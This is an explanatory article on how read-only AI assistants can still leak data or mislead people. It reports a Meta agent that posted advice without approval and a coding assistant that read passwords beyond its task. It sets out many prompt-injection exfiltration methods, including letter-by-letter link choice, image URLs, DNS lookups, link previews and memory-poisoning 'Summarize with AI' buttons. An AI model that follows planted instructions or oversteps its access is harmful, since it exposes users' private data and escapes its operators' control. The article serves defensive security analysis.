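Website owners plant most of these instructions against the automated programs that collect their content. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had planted about 81% of the instructions themselves. Only 13 instructions were meant to steal data, and nine of those targeted only the system prompt. Ordinary visitors could not see 87% of all the instructions. The instructions also tended to last, since 66% of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained a planted instruction in that copy.

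Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained 100 of these planted instructions, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in only 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models given plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that shows a line was hidden, so this common way of preparing pages for a model makes the attack easier. In six runs, the model identified the planted instruction as an attack but still followed it.

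The count is a lower bound because a search for known phrases misses subtle wording, most languages other than English, and any page that shows the instruction only to AI visitors. The figures may also be out of date, since a Google analysis cited by Khodayari and colleagues found that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Common Crawl contains no private mailboxes or company documents, which is the main gap for the office assistant. The assistant is unlikely to encounter a data-stealing instruction on a random web page, but an attacker who wants this company's contracts could email one directly to the manager.

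## How a tool that can only read sends data out

Suppose the attacker emails the manager, and the assistant follows the instruction planted in the message. The attacker now influences the assistant but still has to get the contract's text from it to a computer outside the company. Security engineers call this step exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone who has no right to it. The assistant cannot send mail or upload files, so a security team might expect read-only access to prevent exfiltration.

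### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, a combination called the lethal trifecta. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) defines untrusted content as any text or image that an attacker could control, and outside communication as anything that could carry data out, even a link for the user to click.

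The office assistant has all three without any write permissions. The mailbox provides the first two, because it holds the company's private mail and accepts messages from anyone, and the web browser provides the third.

Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Willison considers the way to send data out generally the easiest to remove, because private data is usually the reason for having the assistant and untrusted content arrives in everyday email. The 2025 post links to reports of such attacks on more than a dozen products since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the way out. But when a company assembles its own mix of tools, no vendor controls the combination.

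The trifecta identifies agents that could leak data, but it doesn't measure how likely a leak is or how much data could escape. The likelihood depends on how well the model resists planted instructions, and the amount depends on the route the data takes out.

### A request for a page is also a message

To fetch a web page, a browser sends the server the page's address, and many servers log every address requested. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an address can also carry data, because whoever writes it can add text to the end. If a planted instruction gets the assistant to add the contract's end date to an address on the attacker's site and open it, the date appears in the attacker's log, whether the server returns an ordinary page or an error.

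Web software distinguishes GET requests, which ask for a page, from POST requests, which submit data. A web tool that can make only GET requests counts as read-only. *The Read-Only Lie*, a post on the blog אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם, points out that this label describes the request method, not the flow of data.

Approval prompts rarely reveal such a request. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) points out that users typically approve a search or retrieval tool as a whole, without seeing the addresses it will request. Even detailed logs often cut off long addresses, and the stolen data may be in the missing part.

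### Ayush Paul's demonstration on Claude

In July 2026, Ayush Paul got Claude to leak personal details through its tool for opening web pages, which Anthropic had designed to prevent this kind of leak. Claude's chat product also has a memory of the user's past conversations. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) explains that the tool could open an address only if the user had typed it or Claude's search tool had returned it. Ordinary software enforced this rule, so it applied even when the model was following a planted instruction. If Claude added the user's details to an address and tried to open it, the software would block the request, because neither the user nor the search tool had supplied that exact address.

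The tool could also open links on pages it had already fetched, which left a gap. Anthropic had disclosed this in its developer documentation, which Willison quoted in September 2025. The documentation included links from fetched pages among the permitted addresses and warned of "residual risk".

Paul built a website for a fake coffee shop, with pages that offered one link for each letter of the alphabet. Text on the site contained instructions for Claude to find the user's profile by moving through the site letter by letter. Claude followed the link for the first letter of the user's name, then the link for the second letter on the next page, and so on. Claude used only the links on Paul's site, but the server logged each request, and together the requests spelled out the name.

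The site showed this text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the page would not have found it. Paul obtained his own name, employer and home city. According to אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם, Claude had worked out the city from the name of a high school hackathon, so the leak included a fact Paul had never told it.

Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it did not pay Paul a reward. It has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched. This makes the tool less useful for browsing, because Claude can no longer move from page to page on a site unless the user or the search tool supplies each address.

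### How much the requests can carry

The size of such a leak can be calculated in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A choice among *N* equally likely links carries log₂ *N* bits, so *k* choices carry *k* × log₂ *N* bits. With 26 links, one for each letter, a request carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. A 12-letter name takes 12 requests, which carry about 56 bits. Paul's pages had a 27th link for the hyphen, and *The Read-Only Lie* estimates that the whole attack took about 30 requests and carried about 143 bits.

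A freely composed address could carry all of this in one request. If each added character can be any of 64 symbols, it carries 6 bits, so 1,000 added characters carry 6,000 bits. That is enough for about 750 characters of ordinary text, such as a paragraph of the supply contract. Paul's method would need about 750 requests to send the same paragraph.

Anthropic's rule was therefore useful even with the gap, because it made stealing a long document impractical. It gave much less protection to short facts, which can be the most valuable. If the supply contract ends within the next ten years, there are about 3,650 possible end dates. Three letters are enough to identify any of them, because they have 26³ = 17,576 combinations. One request can reveal whether the company intends to renew the contract.

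Offering more links helps the attacker only a little, since doubling their number adds one bit per request. Limiting the number of requests is therefore a stronger defence than limiting the number of links. In 2024, ChatGPT could open only 10 addresses per prompt, which limited a similar attack to 10 characters per prompt, according to *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024). *The Read-Only Lie* also suggests watching for long runs of requests to one site with steadily lengthening addresses, but admits that ordinary multi-page documents produce similar patterns.

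### OpenAI's check that an address is already public

OpenAI's defence checks whether a web address existed before the conversation. A separate crawler indexes the public web without access to any user's chats or accounts. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the index. If the address is there, it is unlikely to contain the user's private data, and ChatGPT loads it. If not, the software either has the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

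OpenAI gives a good reason not to rely on a list of trusted sites, though one would be simpler. Many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a request can begin on a trusted site and end on an attacker's. A trusted site may also accept data itself. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, could by default contact only approved domains, which included Anthropic's own. Willison describes how PromptArmor exploited this in January 2026 by planting an instruction that made the agent upload files to Anthropic with the attacker's access key. The attacker could then retrieve the files.

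The check on exact addresses would probably have stopped Paul's site as built, because no crawler could have indexed a page for each of the about 200 trillion possible ten-character strings of letters and hyphens. But Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes a workaround, which OpenAI also acknowledges. An attacker can assign an already indexed page to each letter and digit. That takes only 36 pages, which a larger blog probably has. Embrace The Red suggests preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. This would hinder any message with a repeated letter, though some information could still get out.

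The check also works only where developers have installed it. Embrace The Red found that an earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps. When an address is not in the index and the user sees a warning, the protection depends on how well the user judges an unfamiliar link. OpenAI says frequent warnings can train people to click through without thinking, which is one of its arguments against strict lists of trusted sites.

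### Images and link previews

Removing the assistant's web browser would not be enough to keep data from getting out, because the program that displays the assistant's answer can make web requests too. If an answer includes an image from the web, the chat window normally fetches the image as soon as the answer appears.

The best-known case is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which got past a different safeguard at almost every step:

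1. The attacker sent an employee an email that read like an ordinary business request. Microsoft's detector for planted instructions missed it.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot's search retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot wrote an answer containing an image whose address included confidential information. Microsoft's filter removed links in the usual format but missed a less common one.
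4. The chat window tried to load the image. It could load images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. That service passed the data to the attacker.

The attack worked even though Copilot could not send email by itself. Human review would not have helped, because the data left when the answer appeared on the screen, before the employee could read it. At most, the employee would have noticed what looked like a broken image. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

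Microsoft fixed that chain, but on 3 December 2026 *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more in the same product that steal data without a click. Other vendors have also had trouble with approved domains. The email assistant Superhuman AI allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. Willison explains that a form there will save data contained in a GET request, even though such a request counts as reading. PromptArmor used this to copy the contents of dozens of sensitive emails into an attacker's form.

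Link previews can also send data out. When someone posts a link in Slack or Telegram, the app may fetch the page to show its title and a picture. If an agent's message contains a link with private data in the address, the preview sends out that data before anyone clicks. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, an agent people can talk to through chat apps, was vulnerable to this under its default Telegram settings. Turning off previews prevents this, and Willison (2024) noted that apps posting to Slack can turn them off for their own messages.

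*Silent Egress* (2026) tested agents that preview links automatically and found that an attacker could trigger an unwanted outbound request in about 89% of runs, while the user still received a harmless-looking answer. Safety checks on the text of the answers missed 95% of the successful attacks. The tests ran on a purpose-built local system, so the 89% success rate is weak evidence about commercial products. The 95% miss rate is more informative, because an answer can be free of any sign of what the tools did earlier.

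### Domain-name lookups

Before a computer can contact a website, it must look up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS) to get a numerical address. DNS passes the name to a server chosen by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore read any text placed before the domain in that name, even if a filter later blocks the web request.

Researchers at Zenity Labs used such lookups to extract data from Agentforce, Salesforce's system of agents for customer records. In *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, Poireault (2026) describes how the researchers hid instructions in a public contact form that feeds directly into a company's customer database. When an agent later processed the entry, it retrieved company names and deal sizes and leaked them through DNS. The attack didn't require an account or a click from any employee.

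The leak evaded Trusted URLs, a control Salesforce had introduced after an earlier attack through the same kind of form. In that September 2025 attack, researchers at Noma Security registered an expired domain that was on the approved list for images. Salesforce's fix dealt with links to untrusted domains but did not catch the request used in the later attack.

### Web search that is only partly switched off

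*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) demonstrates an attack in which an agent reads a manipulated blog post, looks up confidential company information and sends it out in a second request with the same search tool. Administrators can often switch off an assistant's web search, which ought to reduce this risk.

Atlassian's agent Rovo works across the company's task tracker, Jira, and its document system, Confluence. It has a setting that disables web search for a whole organisation. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* found that this setting removed the search but left the tool that opens search results. That tool accepted any address the agent composed, including one with the contents of tickets and documents added to it. The attack did not need the user's approval. Someone who returned to the chat afterwards saw the agent's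 suggested ticket updates but no trace of the leak.

An administrator who had switched off web search would reasonably have believed that Rovo could no longer reach the web. The only reliable way to test whether the agent can still do so is to have it request a page from a server the company controls, then check that server's log for the request.

### Messages that an agent may send only to its own user

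Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that can act as well as read. According to Microsoft's documentation, it needs approval before sending an email or a Teams message. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, from May 2026, found that it sends messages without approval when the recipient is the user, and that the user cannot change this.

The exception can leak data because a message to oneself can contain images from outside websites, which load when the user opens the message. PromptArmor planted five lines in an 81-line skill file, a set of instructions that users can add to the agent. The agent followed those lines, collecting download links that work for anyone who has them and putting the links in the addresses of images in a message. When the user opened the message, the links went to the attacker, who could then download the files.

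The attack worked in all five trials. If each trial had the same independent chance of success, the success rate is at least 55% with 95% confidence. This is far higher than the rates in recent tests of planted instructions, probably in part because agents are supposed to follow the instructions in a skill file. Claude Opus 4.7, the more capable model that PromptArmor tried, searched more thoroughly than the model the product selects automatically, so it leaked more files.

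PromptArmor advises reducing what users, and therefore the agent, can open. Administrators can also block downloads from chosen SharePoint sites, but employees then cannot open files from those sites in programs such as Word and Excel.

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting, closes many of these routes at once. OpenAI announced it for organisations in February 2026, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, and began extending it to personal accounts in June. With the setting on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so its page requests never leave OpenAI's network. The setting also disables or limits images from the web, file downloads, deep research and agent mode.

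Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approves of the design because it cuts off the outbound route with fixed rules instead of relying on an AI system to recognise an attack. Willison also concludes that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI says most users don't need the extra protection.

Several gaps remain, all of which OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* acknowledges:

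- Planted instructions can still reach the model through a stored web page or an uploaded file, and can still make its answer wrong.
- In workspaces that a company manages, connected apps stay on unless an administrator disables them.
- The setting does not affect network access in the coding agent Codex.
- Users with personal or self-serve business accounts can switch it off for a single chat.

OpenAI also rates the risk of connected apps in its guidance for administrators, and it doesn't give read access the usual low-risk label. It advises against enabling even read actions for an untrusted app. It rates read actions for a trusted app as medium risk, because they are less likely to send data out but can supply data that another tool then leaks. By this standard, the office assistant's contract connector would need approval both for what it can read and for who runs it. If its maker hosts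 it, every search the assistant makes through it goes to the maker's server, and the search terms may be confidential.

### Agents with separate rights can leak together

A company might try to break up the trifecta by dividing the work among three agents. One reads the database but cannot contact anyone, another sends emails but cannot open the database, and a third, the orchestrator, takes the user's questions and assigns the tasks. The first two look safe when assessed separately. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the combined system was safe in *OMNI-LEAK*.

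The database had a public table of employee information and a private one containing Social Security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only when the person asking had permission to see it. The attacker lacked that permission, so they put an instruction in a text field of the public table and waited for a colleague with permission to ask something harmless, such as which department Mark worked in.

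The database agent then read the planted text, retrieved the private numbers using the colleague's access rights, and returned them with a request to forward them. The orchestrator passed the request on, and the email agent sent the numbers to the attacker. The access control worked as designed, but it could check only who was asking, not whose instruction the agent was following.

Naik and colleagues ran the test 3,000 times on each of five models. When the attacker didn't know the database's layout, GPT-4.1 mini leaked about once in every 7 to 9 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 14 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in 34 to 56. The model o4-mini leaked only when the attacker knew the layout, and even then very rarely. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked in this setup.

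But a resistant model did not protect the system when paired with a weaker one. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini in the other two roles, the attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions. The weaker model paraphrased the planted instruction, so the orchestrator received what looked like a routine request from another model in the system.

These models are all from 2025, and newer ones would probably resist more of the ten attacks. Naik and colleagues warn that even a success rate of 1 in 500 could cause a leak within five days at a company of 100 people. That estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since it assumes that everyone asks a question every day, has permission to see the private data and happens to retrieve the planted record. Regardless of that estimate, the division of labour has a weakness. Separate permissions limit what each agent can do by itself,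 but the agents still pass each other text that can carry both the secret and the instruction to send it.

### Demonstrations and confirmed thefts

Researchers, not criminals, carried out all the attacks described so far. The table also includes ShadowLeak, an attack in which a planted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search a Gmail inbox and send what it found to an outside address.

| Case | Route out | Reported or published | Fixed |
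|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Image in an answer | Reported January 2025 | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT Deep Research) | Page request | Reported June 2025 | Early August 2025 |
| Atlassian Rovo | Page-opening tool | Reported 23 May 2026 | Still open more than two months later |
| Copilot Cowork | Image in a message to the user | Published May 2026 | PromptArmor presented it as a design risk, not a bug |
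| SalesBleed (Salesforce Agentforce) | Domain-name lookup | Reported June 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| Paul's attack (Claude) | Choice of links | Published 9 July 2026 | By 15 July 2026 |

None of the published accounts identifies a customer who lost data. Microsoft said it knew of no use of EchoLeak against customers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the ShadowLeak report was not evidence of a campaign against real victims. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in commercial use.

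No victims are known, which is somewhat reassuring and fits with how rarely researchers find data-stealing instructions on the public web. But a company that hasn't noticed a theft can't be sure none happened, because these attacks leave little evidence. ShadowLeak's requests came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and their company's monitoring might have recorded nothing.

Criminals have used AI agents to look for secrets in at least one confirmed theft. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a campaign called s1ngularity, in which attackers published poisoned versions of software packages that developers install. The malicious code looked for passwords and access keys, and if it found an AI coding agent on the machine, it told the agent to search for them. The attackers then stored the stolen data in public repositories. They already had a program running on each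 victim's computer and used the agent to search the files, so this was not a case of planted text taking over a reading tool.

### Leaks with no attacker

An assistant can also expose data without a planted instruction, by reading more than its task requires. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reports a case from November in which a coding assistant could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs share and that often include passwords. The assistant exposed live passwords and access tokens for a personnel system, and it repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions.

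A password that the tool reads can end up in an answer, a stored chat or a log that many more people can open than the original file, although reading it does not by itself leak it to an outsider.

Human review can even cause a leak. When Claude Code asks to run a new command, the developer can choose "allow always", which saves the exact command in a hidden file, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). If the command contains an access key, a developer who publishes the project without noticing the file also publishes the key.

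The largest such exposure involved agents with write access. Corvin (2026) reports in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* that coding agents placed more than 13,000 images in public repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. A read-only agent could not have posted the images, but it could have included the same customer records in an answer that an employee might then paste somewhere public.

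The office assistant could make this kind of mistake with the supply contract. Suppose the manager asks it to draft a reply to the supplier about the end date, and its search also returns an internal email giving the highest price the company would accept. If the draft mentions that price, the manager can delete it before sending. But a manager who hasn't seen the internal email may assume the supplier already knows the figure.

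## How advice alone causes harm

If the manager overlooks the price in that draft and sends it, the mail server delivers it as an ordinary message from an authorized employee. The assistant needed no permission to send mail. Its answer takes effect when someone with authority believes it and uses their own access to act on it.

The company's other systems cannot detect that someone is acting on a wrong answer from the assistant. A payment system checks who is asking and whether that person may approve the amount, but not why they decided to pay. A payment based on a wrong answer looks the same as one based on a phone call to the supplier. The damage from bad advice also depends on what the reader's account can do, which the assistant's read-only access does not limit. The same wrong answer about database settings is more dangerous when an administrator reads it than when a trainee does.

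### Wrong technical advice at Meta

In March 2026, The Information reported on such a case at Meta, based on internal communications and an incident report. Events unfolded as follows:

1. A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum.
2. An engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse the question.
3. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer should have seen it.
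4. A second employee followed the advice, which was wrong.
5. For almost two hours, employees could open company and user data that they had no authorisation to see.

Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said no user data was mishandled, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

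The agent was not strictly read-only, because it could post on the forum, and it did so without the human review that should have come first. But data was exposed only when an employee acted on the post, using access that the agent itself did not need. A strictly read-only agent could have shown the engineer the same answer, and the engineer could have pasted it into the forum by hand. Human review would have let the engineer check the answer before it was posted, but the engineer had asked the agent for help with the question and might not have noticed the mistake.

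Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, argued that the agent had only answered a question and that a human could have given the same bad advice. Clayton added that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks". The Verge objected that a human might have tested the advice further before sharing it.

Clayton is right about how the harm occurred, but this doesn't support rating tools that only advise as low risk. If an agent's advice can do as much damage as a colleague's, it needs at least the same checks before anyone applies it to a sensitive system. The employee also did not mistake the agent for a colleague, since a disclaimer identified the post as automated and Clayton said the employee's reply showed that they knew.

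In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, chief executive of the AI safety company RAIDS AI, said the agent had needed only a person who trusted its output, not privileged access, to cause a breach. Kairinos sells products for this kind of problem, but the sequence of events supports his point.

### An invented football match in Birmingham

The second case involved a police force and a much longer chain of people. Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council had convened a safety advisory group, in which the police and other organisations advise on the safety of sports events. On 16 October, after a recommendation from West Midlands Police, the group decided that no Maccabi fans should attend.

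A police report prepared for the group's next meeting said that Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. The error came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, and a member of the force described it to inspectors as "an AI hallucination".

Together, two official inquiries establish what the police told the advisory group and when, which makes it possible to estimate how much the invented match mattered. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) is a January letter to the home secretary with interim findings from Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) is a parliamentary report from February.

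| Date (2025) | What the police gave the advisory group | Invented match included? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Oral briefing, broadly accurate according to Cooke | No |
| 10 October | Letter with inaccurate claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search | No |
| 16 October | Oral briefing that did not repeat the letter's errors; the group decided on the ban | No |
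| 24 October | Written report that repeated the letter's errors and added others | Yes |

The invented match cannot have persuaded the group to impose the ban, because it first appeared in a document written a week later. It could have helped keep the ban in place, since the group's chair had described the 24 October meeting as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". But it was only one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the report, and several of the others were more directly about how dangerous the fans were.

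The other claims from Copilot probably mattered more. The police told reviewers that the "tipping point" was their assessment of the disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the key claims about that disorder came from a Copilot query, and some AI-derived material was already in the letter of 10 October, six days before the decision. The briefing on 16 October left out the letter's errors, but Cooke thought the commanders would still have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

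Copilot's share of the blame is hard to isolate. The committee attributes only some of the letter's questionable claims to AI. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, had affected how the force assessed the fans. A force that already expected trouble from the fans would have been less inclined to question an AI answer that predicted it.

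The police could have checked some of the errors against documents they already had. Their report said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. But Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The force had reviewed official Dutch reports that confirmed this.

Several people could have caught these errors. A senior officer compiled the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. But some of the material had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The committee found that the advisory group then failed to challenge the evidence enough, although the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. The group was reluctant to second-guess a partner organisation on its own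 subject.

The origin of the information also became hard to trace. In December, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee that the match had come from "social media scraping". In January, he said that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Six days later, he wrote to the committee to correct this. Staff had not initially told him about the use of Copilot, and the committee concluded that he had not misled it on purpose. By the time a claim reaches a formal report, readers may be unable to tell that it came from an AI tool and needs checking.

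The force had not authorised the use of Copilot either. In a Commons statement recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th February 2026* (2026), the committee's chair said that the force was still considering the use of AI at the time. The committee found it extraordinary that nobody had cross-checked the information, "whether from AI or elsewhere".

The police conduct watchdog, the IOPC, announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges, but has not found, that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC also says the report of 24 October "underpinned" the decision, a description that fits the later reconsideration better than the original vote on 16 October.

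### Slanting an assistant on purpose

Nobody had tried to mislead the police or the Meta employee. But if honest mistakes can change what people do, a company with something to sell has a reason to influence the answers deliberately. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes businesses that already try, using the memory that many assistants keep between conversations. The method works like this:

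1. A company adds a "Summarize with AI" button to a blog post or an email.
2. A reader clicks it, which opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in.
3. The request asks for a summary, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
4. If the assistant saves this, it treats the note as one of the user's own preferences.
5. Weeks later, the user asks for a recommendation, and the assistant may favour that company.

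In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance and health. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Besides presenting the company as a trusted source, some requests inserted complete marketing copy into the assistant's memory. Ready-made tools for building the buttons are freely available, and their makers advertise them as a way to increase a site's presence in AI answers.

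This method puts the text in the box where the user types, so the assistant receives it as the user's own message. A model that had learned to ignore every instruction in a web page could still follow this one.

If the office assistant has a memory, it can write to that memory even when it is labelled read-only because it can't change the mailbox or the contract database. The company would need to ask separately whether the assistant can save notes, who can cause it to do so and whether employees can see them.

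Blocking outbound data does not stop recommendation poisoning, because the harm reaches the user in the answer and the attacker doesn't need to receive anything. Even ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does not fully prevent it. The lethal trifecta also fails as a test here, since an assistant with no private data and no way to contact outsiders can still recommend the wrong supplier.

Microsoft counted attempts and gives no figure for how many changed an assistant's answers. Effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its examples of serious harm are hypothetical. In one, a finance chief who clicked such a button weeks earlier commits millions to a cloud supplier. In another, a parent asks whether an online game is safe for an eight-year-old, and the assistant doesn't mention the game's unmoderated chat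 because it has learned to treat the publisher as an authority.

Web pages carry promotional instructions too. In a survey of the public web, Khodayari and colleagues found one site with the same instruction on 540 pages, which was for AI systems to treat the page as the authority on its topic and to distrust other sources. About 18% of the planted instructions in the survey's main sample were in job postings, marketplace listings and other material from outside contributors. An assistant that trusts a reputable marketplace may therefore be reading text from any of its sellers.

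These crude instructions seldom worked in the researchers' tests. Subtler text may work better, such as the seller-written text that steered recommendations in tests by Wang and colleagues.

Users can inspect and delete an assistant's saved memories, and Microsoft publishes search queries that security teams can run to find suspicious links in company email. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to justify a doubtful recommendation and give references, which may reveal that the only reference is the recommended company's own website. But the assistant still has the same note in its memory when it answers, and it may cite good sources for a choice it would not have made without the note.

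### Experiments on slanted advice

A slanted answer does harm only if it changes what people think or do, and researchers have tested whether it does in several settings. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant configured to argue that it is good, and others had one configured to argue that it is bad.

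A separate group of 500 judges then rated the opinions in the posts, and the writers completed a survey about their own attitudes. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts and the writers' survey answers, so the writers did not just accept convenient wording and keep their earlier views. But they took the survey right after the writing task, so it can't show how long the change lasted.

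Shopping is closer to choosing a supplier. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two randomised studies with 2,012 participants and five leading models. The conditions ranged from ordinary search results with sponsored placements to a chatbot that covertly promoted sponsored products. The researchers concluded that a chatbot can be highly effective at persuading shoppers, and that shoppers don't notice most of its influence.

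The study also tested whether disclosing the promotion would help. In one condition, participants received an explicit warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those products throughout the session. Only 35.1% correctly identified which products the chatbot had promoted, though this was an improvement on the conditions without a warning.

The 35.1% measures whether people recognised the promotion, not whether they resisted it. A shopper might misremember the labels and still choose well, or recognise the promotion and buy the product anyway. Still, the result shows that an office could not rely on employees to report slanted advice, because many would not know they had received any.

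*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that warning people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced persuasion. The study tested chatbots that argued for policy positions. It showed this warning to 497 people, while another 494 saw a label before the chat saying that they would be talking to an AI.

The difference between the AI label and the disclosure of intent matters for companies that rely on the label. In the control group, which saw no label, 98% of participants still knew afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot, so the label added almost no new information. The disclosure of intent gave participants a reason to be sceptical, although only 79.1% recalled it at the end, compared with 97.8% for the AI label.

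The Meta employee had the equivalent of the AI label and still did not check the advice. An intent disclosure might have worked better in a case of deliberate persuasion, but someone has to know about the intent to disclose it. A shop knows which products it has set its chatbot to promote, but the company running the office assistant doesn't know that a supplier has planted a note in a manager's memory settings. A warning on every answer that it might contain hidden promotion would be accurate, but it would not help employees tell which answers deserved suspicion.

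In all of these experiments, the researchers designed the slant, and participants usually had little at stake in the topic. A manager spending a company's money may check more carefully than a study volunteer, but may also have less time.

### Why an omission is harder to check than a false statement

Checking for a false statement, such as a wrong end date for the supply contract, may be tedious, but the manager reviewing the advice knows what to look up and when the check is finished.

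Suppose the manager instead asks whether to renew the contract. The assistant retrieves 20 documents and bases its answer on four: the price list, a delivery report from a good month and two friendly emails. It recommends renewal. The manager opens all four sources and finds every statement in the answer accurate. The other 16 documents include three complaints about late deliveries, which the answer does not mention.

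To find the complaints, the manager would have to read the remaining documents or repeat the search, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save. Even that might not be enough, because planted text can influence which documents the assistant searches for. Every summary leaves things out, so an omission alone doesn't prove that anything went wrong, and the manager must also judge whether the missing material would have changed the decision.

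*Reactive Writers* (2026) observed a similar problem among people writing with an opinionated assistant. They controlled each decision and accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could evaluate only the ideas the assistant had selected. The interface also drew their attention to the suggestions as they wrote. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, and its findings apply most clearly to assistants that push one side of an argument. Still, it shows how someone can review every suggestion carefully and end up with a one-sided text.

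Bias in a choice among good options is even harder to detect, because no single answer contains an error. Suppose three suppliers are equally suitable, and an unbiased assistant would recommend each a third of the time. If a planted note raises one supplier's share to a half, each recommendation of that supplier is still defensible, and the bias is visible only across many recommendations.

By a standard sample-size calculation, an auditor would need about 50 comparable answers to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from one-third to one-half, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. An employee who chooses a supplier once a year will never see enough answers to detect the increase. The company could generate them by asking the same question many times, with and without the assistant's memory, but only if it already suspected a problem with that question.

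### Comparison with decisions made without the tool

People would not necessarily decide better without an assistant. An assistant's advice also prevents mistakes, which are less visible than the ones it causes. For example, nobody writes an incident report when an assistant reminds a manager of a notice period in time. The fair comparison is therefore with the decision the same person would have made without the tool, under the same time pressure.

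In a simple model, let *h* be the share of questions the manager would get wrong alone, *w* the share the assistant gets wrong, and *c* the catch rate, the share of the assistant's wrong answers that the manager notices and corrects. If the manager accepts every correct answer, the error rate with the assistant is *w*(1 − *c*). The assistant reduces errors whenever this is less than *h*.

Suppose the manager alone would be wrong 10% of the time, the assistant is wrong 4% of the time, and the manager catches a quarter of the assistant's errors. The error rate with the assistant is then 4% × 0.75 = 3%. The company avoids seven errors per 100 questions, even though the manager misses three-quarters of the assistant's mistakes. A good tool with weak review can be better than no tool, so a company that banned the assistant after one bad answer might be worse off.

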